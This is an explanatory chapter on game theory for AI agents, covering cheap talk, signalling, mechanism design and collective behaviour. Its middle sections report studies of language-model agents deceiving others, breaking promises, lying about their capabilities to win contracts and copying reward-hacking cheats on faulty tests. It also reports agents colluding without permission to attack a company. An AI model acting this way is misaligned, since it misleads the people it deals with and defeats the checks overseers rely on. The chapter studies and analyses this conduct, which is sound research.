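"High" covers a wider range than "low" because the customer has more reason to doubt high claims. With a bias of b, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. This agent's bias is 0.1, so three messages would need intervals of length ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8. These add up to more than 1 for any positive ℓ, so the agent can use at most two messages. With a bias of 0.01 it could use up to seven, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it could convey nothing.

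| With b = 0.1 | Customer's average loss | Shop's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals the exact need | 0 | 0.010 |
| Two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| No information | 0.083 | 0.093 |

With two messages, the shop loses about four times as much as it would if its agent revealed the exact need. It would do better if it could commit the agent to honesty, but cheap talk doesn't allow that.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the agent's position, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias instead of sending vague messages, and so revealed far more than they would in any equilibrium. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. Whether the prompt stressed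 honesty or payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt told them how many intervals to use, the models with built-in reasoning named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, which shows that they were able to play the equilibrium.

These models gained nothing by exaggerating, but only because the listener was a program that was fitted to their messages and learned to subtract the bias. A customer who took the number at face value would buy exactly what the shop wanted.

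### Signals that cost something

A speaker nobody believes may still be able to prove its claim by its actions. In a signalling game, nature picks player 1's type, player 1 learns it and acts, and player 2 responds to the action without knowing the type.

The best-known example is Michael Spence's model of education. A worker's talent θ is either 1 or 2, and employers pay what they expect the worker to be worth. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and e units of it cost a worker e/θ, which is half as much for talented workers. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with e units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less talented worker would get 2 − e by studying and 1 by not studying, so they won't study if e is at least 1. A talented worker would get 2 − e/2 by studying, so they will study if e is at most 2. Any e between 1 and 2 therefore gives a separating equilibrium, in which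 only talented workers study and employers can tell the two types apart.

In a pooling equilibrium, every worker gets the same amount of education and employers pay everyone the average productivity. If half the workers are talented, the average is 1.5. A talented worker who separates gets at most 2 − ½ = 1.5 after the cost of education, which is no better. If only one worker in five is talented, the average is 1.2, so a talented worker can do better by separating.

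A signal works only if it costs a liar more than an honest speaker. Suppose a seller's agent claims that a product is reliable and offers to forfeit 100 dollars if the product fails. If reliable products fail 5 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 50 per cent, the offer costs an honest seller 5 dollars on average and a dishonest one 50. If winning the buyer's trust is worth 30 dollars to either seller, only the honest one makes the offer. If the forfeit were 20 dollars, both would make it, because it would cost the dishonest seller only 10 dollars on average.

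Actions can also reveal information that a player would rather hide. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, nature picks one of two zero-sum games with equal probability, and only player 1 knows which. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Down | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Player 1's dominant move is Up in game 1 and Down in game 2. But if player 1 plays the dominant move each time, player 2 can tell which game it is and answers Up with Right and Down with Left, so player 1 averages 1.5. If player 1 always plays Down, player 2 learns nothing about which game it is, and player 1 averages 2.5 whatever player 2 does.

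### What counts as deception

The simplest definition of deception is making a false statement. A researcher can apply it by comparing an agent's words with the facts, without knowing the agent's intentions. But this definition includes honest mistakes and leaves out true statements that mislead.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a stricter definition in 2023, using causal games, which are diagrams of a game that show which variables influence which. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if three conditions hold:

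- the speaker intentionally causes the listener to believe the claim;
- the claim is false;
- the speaker doesn't believe it.

Belief and intention are defined by behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true. It intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that some other action would serve it just as well if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

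A third approach, from psychology, sorts deceptive messages by method. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) distinguishes falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (misleading with vague but technically true language).

Suppose a buyer needs a battery that lasts ten hours, and the seller's agent has one that lasts six.

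| What the agent says | False statement? | Meant to cause a false belief? | Equivocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It lasts ten hours", knowing that it doesn't | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It lasts ten hours", because of a misprint in its data | Yes | No | No |
| "Most customers find it lasts all day", which is true | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure how long it lasts", which is true | No | No | No |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because both statements are vague and true. To identify equivocation, a researcher has to know what information the agent had and why it chose those words.

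A false statement also doesn't always produce a false belief. The models that added their bias to every number reported false values, but the fitted listener still recovered the true ones. Likewise, a bluff in Kuhn poker doesn't mislead an opponent who knows the equilibrium. A player who checks with a queen and then faces a bet knows that the bettor holds a jack one time in four.

### Cicero

The dispute over Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, was largely about intentions. In the game, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they don't have to do what they said they would. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

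Meta designed Cicero to base its messages on its planned moves. A planning program used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. A language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Meta had trained this model on messages from human games, labelled with the moves the sender probably had in mind. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical or would harm Cicero's position. Cicero therefore tended to tell other players its current plans, but it replanned as the game went on and had no rule against breaking earlier promises.

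Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then assured England that it would help defend that area. If Cicero was still planning the attack when it reassured England, this was deception by Ward and colleagues' definition. But its planner may have briefly switched to defending England, in which case the promise was sincere and Cicero broke it later. The order of events makes deception more likely, but only a record of Cicero's plans at that moment could confirm it.

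Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Tying messages to moves couldn't have prevented this false claim because it wasn't about a move.

### Broken promises

More recent experiments record what agents plan as well as what they say. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards, it saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them.

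One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner nets 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. But whatever the others order, a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

The table shows how often agents broke their word in groups that all ran on the same model.

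| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link (the least effort sets everyone's reward) | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

These rates are a poor guide to who gained. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and each got a payoff of 2. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and averaged 2.99. The Claude agents all lied in the first round, but once they had seen the results, they mostly admitted that they were ordering expensive dishes.

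In mixed groups, a lone Llama agent did much worse than the other models. When it announced first, it got 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which got 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which got 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. The lone Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this explanation. But in all-Llama groups, agents ordered cheap dishes even after the others had announced expensive ones, so they can't simply have been following what they heard.

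Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied promises in a public-goods game. In each of 20 rounds, five agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Contributions grew by 60 per cent and were shared equally, so each token returned 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it. The researchers counted a promise as false when the agent's contribution differed from its stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 per cent.

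Although nothing enforced the promises, public messages raised the share of decisions with a non-zero contribution from 59 to 92 per cent in groups without a manager. The main exception was Alibaba's Qwen Plus, which broke 13.3 per cent of its explicit promises across all the experiments, about ten times the rate of any other model. A manager who could punish agents made Qwen contribute more often but did not stop it from making false promises.

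Some models also seemed to make fewer false promises when punishment was public. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 made none when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but their rates of false promises rose to between 2 and 4.3 per cent when punishment was anonymous. Gemini's rate also rose, from 4.2 to 7.3 per cent, while DeepSeek's stayed at zero and Qwen's at about 21 per cent. Each setup had only five runs, and the study gives no margins of error, so the small increases could be due to chance.

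### Claims that nobody can check

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents lied about what they could do. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and neither could fully meet the client's needs. In one scenario, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, while the other could meet the deadline but charged at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said.

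Each agent then completed a five-round session, reflected on it and rewrote its strategy once. The table shows results for agents whose instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Sessions with a false claim before | Sessions with a false claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
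| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents are free to improve themselves, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The agents already lied in most sessions while they were still losing, so they must have improved at something besides deciding to lie, such as making their lies more convincing or answering the client's needs more directly. The starting win rates are also hard to interpret, because the client had to choose one of two bidders, yet no model won more than 12 per cent of the initial contests in either position.

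In a smaller test on ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents to improve honestly and others to use deception. Honest instructions also worked well, and Gemini won every contract with them. However, by the study's count, the "honest" agents still made false claims, and Gemini and Kimi made more per session than agents without such guidance. When the researchers tried strategies learned in one scenario on nine new ones, Qwen won every contract with the deceptive strategy and 67 per cent with the honest one. Honest strategies are harder to reuse because the bidder has to find a real advantage each time, while a lie about deadlines works on almost any client.

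### Vague talk in Among Us

Outright lies were rare when Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few "impostors" try to kill the other players without being caught. In each game, four to eight copies of the small model Llama 3.2 moved around a spaceship, met to discuss their suspicions and voted on whom to throw out. Another model, Gemini, classed 91.2 per cent of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2 per cent as falsification and 0.7 per cent as concealment, with the rest unclassified. None of these three types predicted which side won.

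The 91.2 per cent figure probably overstates how much the agents deceived one another. The labels appear to cover innocent players as well as impostors, and innocent players can also be vague, often because they saw nothing. Equivocation was more common in games where players ejected more suspects, which the researchers attribute to social pressure. But those games also had more meetings, so there was more talk of every kind.

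### Can a language model intend to deceive?

One objection to all these studies is that a language model only produces likely text, so words like "lie" and "intend" don't apply to it. Milkowski and Weninger partly agree, noting that training can produce evasive language without intention. Safety training penalises clear falsehoods but may reward hedging, so a model might be vague whether or not it is concealing information.

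Ward and colleagues' definition depends on how the agent would act if the circumstances changed, so a model doesn't need conscious thoughts to meet it. For example, a researcher could tell the battery seller's agent that the buyer already believes the battery lasts ten hours. If the agent then stops making the claim, it was probably making it to create that belief. If it repeats the claim anyway, the cause is more likely a habit or a mistake.

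None of the four studies ran exactly this test, but three provide related evidence. In the diner's dilemma, nearly all the broken promises by GPT-5.2 and Llama followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. Ying and colleagues found that Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80 per cent of turns, and that agents without special guidance recognised all their own false claims when asked, so they weren't simply confused about the facts. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action, but the plans are still useful evidence because they predicted the actions. In the public-goods game, Qwen's false promises looked more like a habit, since their rate hardly changed with who could see the punishments.

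Planning to say something false isn't enough for deception. The Llama agents planned to announce expensive dishes and order cheap ones, but the others ordered cheap dishes anyway, so it's unclear what belief the announcements were meant to create. The objection is a good reason not to infer intentions from a single message or a rate of broken promises, but it is much weaker when an agent's false claims appear in its plans and serve its goal.

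### Why the studies disagree about whether deception pays

A lie benefits the liar only if the listener acts on it, and it keeps working only if the listener doesn't find out or can't respond. In the bidding contests, the client couldn't check any claim and never dealt with the bidder again, so lying carried no risk. In Among Us, players can compare stories and throw out a suspect, so a vague answer is safer than a specific lie. The GPT-5.2 diners saw each other's orders after every round and gave each other trust scores close to the minimum, so their announcements fooled nobody and they gained nothing from lying.

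The studies also don't separate the effect of lying from the effect of the selfish act that goes with it. The Claude agents did well against a lone Llama agent, but a diner gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish regardless of what it announced. In the public-goods game, an agent that promises 15 tokens and gives none keeps an extra 10.2 for that round, but an agent that gave nothing and said so would keep the same amount. To measure what a lie adds, researchers would have to fix an agent's action, vary only whether it announced that action truthfully, and compare how the others responded.

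O'Neill and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of deception in their conquest game, because they changed only one agent's instructions. Deception worked against trusting opponents there, but ordinary hard bargaining worked almost as well.

### The listener's side

Anthropic tested how well its models notice when a source is lying. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout saw part of the truth, with some overlap between them. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The prompt never mentioned that a source might be unreliable, but a careful listener could discover this because the liar's reports would eventually contradict those of honest scouts.

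As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, which were to trust every report or to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result.

Making agents more suspicious of everyone wouldn't solve the problem. If one scout in four lies half the time, one report in eight is false. A listener that ignored all reports would lose seven true ones for every lie it avoided, while a listener that identified the liar and ignored only that scout would lose one.

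A listener could instead accept only reports that a second source confirms. This would stop a lone liar, but it would also exclude any fact that only one agent knows. Hidden-profile votes depend on such facts, and most groups of agents already get those votes wrong. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, just as a court discounts a witness who stands to gain from the verdict. Human institutions also record who has been reliable, while agents usually meet with no reputation to lose. A lasting reputation would work much like the seller's deposit, because a liar would have more to lose by speaking than an honest agent would.

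## Large populations of agents

Reputation helps when agents can recognise each other, but in a large population an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Often an agent's payoff depends only on how many others make the same choice, not on who they are. A driver's travel time, for example, depends on how many cars are on the road. This lets game theorists describe a game with thousands of players without an impossibly large payoff table.

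### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. Each resource r has a cost cᵣ(k) when k players use it. A player's payoff is minus the total cost of the resources it uses:

uᵢ(a) = −Σ cᵣ(nᵣ)

where the sum runs over the resources in player i's action and nᵣ is the number of players using r.

Suppose 50 commuters choose between two identical roads, and each road takes 20 + 1.6n minutes when n of them use it. If 30 take road A and 20 take road B, the trips take 68 and 52 minutes. A driver who switches from A to B then takes 20 + 1.6 × 21 = 53.6 minutes, saving 14.4 minutes. Drivers can keep shortening their trips by switching until each road has 25 drivers and takes 60 minutes. Another switch would add 1.6 minutes to that driver's trip.

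Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove that every congestion game is a potential game, the kind in which players who take turns switching to better actions must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The potential function is

P(a) = −Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)]

When the driver leaves road A, that road's last term, 68, drops out of the sum, and a new term, 53.6, is added for road B. The sum falls by 14.4, exactly the time the driver saves. Every congestion game therefore has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

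The argument requires players to switch one at a time. If all 30 drivers on road A moved at once, everyone would be on road B and take 100 minutes. Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, from 1994, shows how shared reasoning causes such swings. A hundred people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. Any forecast that they all share and act on will be wrong, because everyone goes if it predicts a quiet night and nobody goes if it predicts a crowd.

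According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), simple agents can keep a bar's attendance near capacity if their strategies are varied, but when agents reason alike, attendance swings between overcrowding and empty seats. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the same problem in the minority game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win.

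### The price of anarchy

With two identical roads, the equilibrium is also the best result for the drivers as a group. In an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, it isn't. Traffic between two towns can take a wide road, which always takes an hour, or a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still need an hour, but the rest would need only half an hour, for an average of 3/4. No other split does better, because the average time is

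x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest at x = 1/2.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. No road network, however large, has a higher ratio if each road's delay is a linear function ax + b of its traffic x, with a and b not negative. The ratio can be much higher if delays rise suddenly near capacity. If the narrow road takes xᵖ hours, the price of anarchy is about 1.6 for p = 2 and 18 for p = 100, and it grows without limit as p increases. Central control can therefore reduce total delay only a little when delays build up steadily, but a great deal when a system works well until it is nearly full.

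Extra road capacity can make every trip longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. Suppose two routes each have one narrow road and one wide road, but in opposite order. Traffic splits evenly and each trip takes 1.5 hours. Now someone builds a shortcut between the midpoints that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. Each driver gains by taking it, so everyone ends up on both narrow roads and each trip takes 2 hours.

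### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand a change of strategy by one player. In a large population, a whole group of newcomers can arrive with a different strategy, for example when a company releases a new agent. An evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept from biology, is one that a small group of newcomers can't displace. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy s′ and any small enough share ε of newcomers,

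u(s, (1 − ε)s + εs′) > u(s′, (1 − ε)s + εs′)

An established strategy s earns more than a new strategy s′ in a population that mixes the two if s does better than s′ against s, or if they do equally well against s and s does better against s′.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is the hawk–dove game. Two animals want the same food, which is worth 6. A hawk fights for it and a dove doesn't. Two doves share the food, and a fight between two hawks lowers each one's payoff by 5.

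| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2, −2 | 6, 0 |
| Dove | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

If others play hawk with probability h, a hawk gets 6 − 8h on average and a dove gets 3 − 3h. These are equal at h = 3/5, so playing hawk with probability 3/5 is an equilibrium. Newcomers that play hawk with any other probability q do equally well against the established population, so stability depends on how each strategy does against the newcomers. Against them, the established strategy gets 5(q − 3/5)² more on average than the newcomers' own strategy, which is positive for every q other than 3/5. Newcomers that are too aggressive hurt each other, and those that are too meek give up food to the established animals.

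A stable strategy is not necessarily good for the population. In this equilibrium, each animal gets an average payoff of 1.2. A population made up only of doves would average 3, but it would not be stable, because a single hawk among them would get 6.

Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a best response to itself. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does strictly better against itself than any alternative does. In the drivers' game, driving on the left and driving on the right both meet this condition. If a share ε of a left-driving population switches to the right, driving on the left still earns 1 − ε and driving on the right earns ε, so left remains better until half have switched. After a small disturbance, the replicator dynamic brings a population back to a stable strategy.

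### Conventions without a leader

Stability explains why a convention lasts once everyone follows it, but not how it starts. Shoham and Leyton-Brown imagine factory robots that can attach parts with either of two widgets. Both work, but robots that meet with different widgets do worse because they have to convert. The widgets came out after the robots were finished, so the designer couldn't program in a choice between them. Each robot has to decide from its own experience, using a rule that ignores the names of the options and the identities of the other robots.

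One such rule is "highest cumulative reward". A robot adds up what each widget has earned it over its last m meetings, and switches if the other widget's total is higher. Suppose a match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and a robot has earned 2 with widget A and never tried B. After three mismatches its total for A is −1, below B's 0, so it switches. If robots meet in random pairs and all follow this rule, the probability that they have settled on a single widget approaches 1 as the number of meetings grows. After that, none of them has a reason to switch. This theorem doesn't establish which widget they will choose or how long they will take to settle.

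*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models also form conventions this way. In each step, two of 24 agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters, and the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the whole population converged on one letter. Groups of 200 also converged.

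The models didn't treat the letters as interchangeable, however. When the only options were Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move. This is not statistically different from chance, so a test of a single agent without any memories would have found no bias. By their third encounter, they chose M 56 per cent of the time. The preference appeared only in agents with certain memories. An agent that had failed to match by playing M and then by playing Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often, which increased the lead.

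*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can also strengthen or reverse a single agent's existing preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a lone Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a few dozen agents may not reveal what thousands would do. To study such large groups, the researchers measured how each model responds to every possible memory and used those measurements to simulate the agents.

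A convention is harder to overturn when the group prefers it more strongly. Ashery and colleagues took populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority has needed to make up about 25 per cent of the group to change everyone's choice. Among the language models, the required share ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. In one case, a Llama 3.1 population abandoned its weaker convention without any outside pressure.

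These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact shares are out of date. The more lasting finding is that the tipping point depends on the model and on which convention is in place. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform to the majority stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

### When the agents are copies

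Most of the theory so far assumes that players decide separately. Copies of one model don't, at least not fully, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Anthropic found several examples in its experiments:

- When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.
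- Agents that managed jobs for a system with limited capacity wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents are more likely to all make the same mistake at once if they are copies of one another. If 100 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making some mistake, on average one will make it, and the chance that they all do is practically zero. If the agents are perfect copies in identical situations, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 make it together. Anderson argues that for this reason a program that monitors agents should run on a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family.

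A shared message can lead agents to make the same choice, even when it is meant to help. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini played the two-road game above for 60 rounds. The agents knew their own recent travel times, and the experiment varied what else they were told each day.

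| Daily message | What the agents did | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all switched roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | Smaller swings | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | Stayed close to an even split | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that others might switch to that road | About 96% stayed on the crowded road | 95 minutes |

With the warning, the agents avoided the nearly empty road because they expected the others to take it. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The split therefore wasn't an equilibrium, yet it lasted for 100 rounds when the researchers extended the runs. Agents that chose a road by tossing a coin every morning would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than the average under any of the messages.

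Variety shortened trips, even when only the messages differed. In groups of 20, trips averaged 95 minutes if everyone got the warning, 71 if everyone got travel times, and 65 if five got the warning and the rest got travel times. Groups of people given the same warning stayed near an even split between the roads. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes while the agents' averaged 80. However, Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road, and GPT-5.4 mini didn't get fully stuck when it could reason before choosing.

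### Whether likeness helps cooperation

Similarity between agents can also solve a social dilemma. Suppose user 1 in the two-user congestion game believes that if it switched from C to D, user 2 would do the same with probability p. Switching then gives user 1 an expected payoff of −3p instead of −1, so C is at least as good if p is 1/3 or more. Grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 1/3 too, because in both cases D is unattractive only if the other user is likely enough to run D as well. The thresholds also match in the public-goods game.

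*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define an equilibrium for similar agents. If p is 0, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If p is 1, exact copies must choose whatever strategy is best for everyone when all of them use it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, user 1 should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause user 2's, so D is still better whatever user 2 does. According to evidential decision theory, user 1 should also consider what its choice reveals about user 2's. The evidential argument is unusually strong for copies of a program, since the same computation may produce both choices.

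Language models also differ in when they cooperate. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of trials, but never cooperated at 100 per cent. These rates come from only ten trials at each level. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

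A high similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is accurate. In later tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. An agent that cooperates because of such a score is easy to exploit, since a rival could claim to be similar and then defect.

Likeness helps mainly when the agents should all do the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma they should, so a copy that takes its likeness into account has a reason to cooperate. On the two roads, or when two warehouse robots choose between aisles, they should do different things. Two identical robots with nothing to tell them apart can do no better than toss coins, which puts them in different aisles half the time. Serial numbers would fix this if the robot with the lower number always took aisle A and the other took aisle B.

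Similarity alone doesn't make agents cooperate, however. The agents in Anthropic's job queue would all have done better if they had all sent fewer requests, and each would have held back if it had assumed that the others would act as it did. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

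### How behaviour spreads

Agents can also come to behave alike by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and allowed agents to report the fault instead. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

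Agents working in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

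A cheat in the record could encourage others by showing that cheating is allowed or how to do it, and both seem to matter. When the record contained a cheat but nothing about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When agents working alone had no cheat to copy but read that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Without warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. That comparison may exaggerate neighbours' influence, since anything that led one agent to cheat, such as a lack of warnings in its network,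 could have affected its neighbours too. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because they changed only what agents saw.

In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating down to 12 per cent. In the teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the check had already accepted it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would start or spread in ordinary work.

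Agents have also acted together outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another cooperated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Open networks such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are harder to learn from. If thousands of agents there start posting about the same idea, they may have copied it from each other, produced it independently because they run on the same model, or been told to post it by their owners. A researcher can't tell which from the posts alone. Agents may also join a group because they already tend to behave like its members. To measure how much agents influence each other, a researcher would have to change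 what some of them see and keep everything else the same, as Vaid did.

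## Designing the rules agents play by

Whoever runs a marketplace or a network for agents can usually change its rules. Mechanism design, sometimes called game theory in reverse, starts with the result a designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. This is hard because the right result usually depends on things only the agents know and may lie about, such as how much each values an item.

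Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a mechanism as a pair (A, M), where A lists the actions open to each agent and M gives the outcome of every combination of actions. The mechanism and the agents' private preferences together form a Bayesian game. Ideally, every agent has a dominant strategy in that game, because then no agent has to predict what the others will do.

### The second-price auction

Suppose three agents value an item at 10, 8 and 5 dollars, and the seller wants it to go to the agent who values it most. If the winner pays its own bid, every agent has a reason to bid below its value, and how far below depends on what it expects the others to bid. The agent that values the item at 10 dollars can lose it by underestimating the other bids.

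In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value v is then a dominant strategy. Let m be the highest bid among the other agents:

- If m is below v, a truthful bid wins and gains v − m. Any other winning bid pays the same price, and a losing bid gives up the gain.
- If m is above v, a truthful bid loses and gains 0. A bid high enough to win would cost more than the item is worth.
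- If m equals v, the agent gains 0 whether it wins or loses.

In the example, the agent that values the item at 10 wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later generalised the idea to almost any joint decision with payments. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), each agent i reports its value vᵢ(x) for every option x. The mechanism picks the option x* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

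pᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(x₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ vⱼ(x*)

where both sums leave out agent i, and x₋ᵢ is the option that would have won without it. Each agent thus pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. In the auction, the second agent would have gained 8 if the first had stayed away, so the first pays 8.

An agent's payoff is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the other agents' reported values for that outcome, minus a term that its report can't affect. If the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises this payoff, so no false report can earn the agent more.

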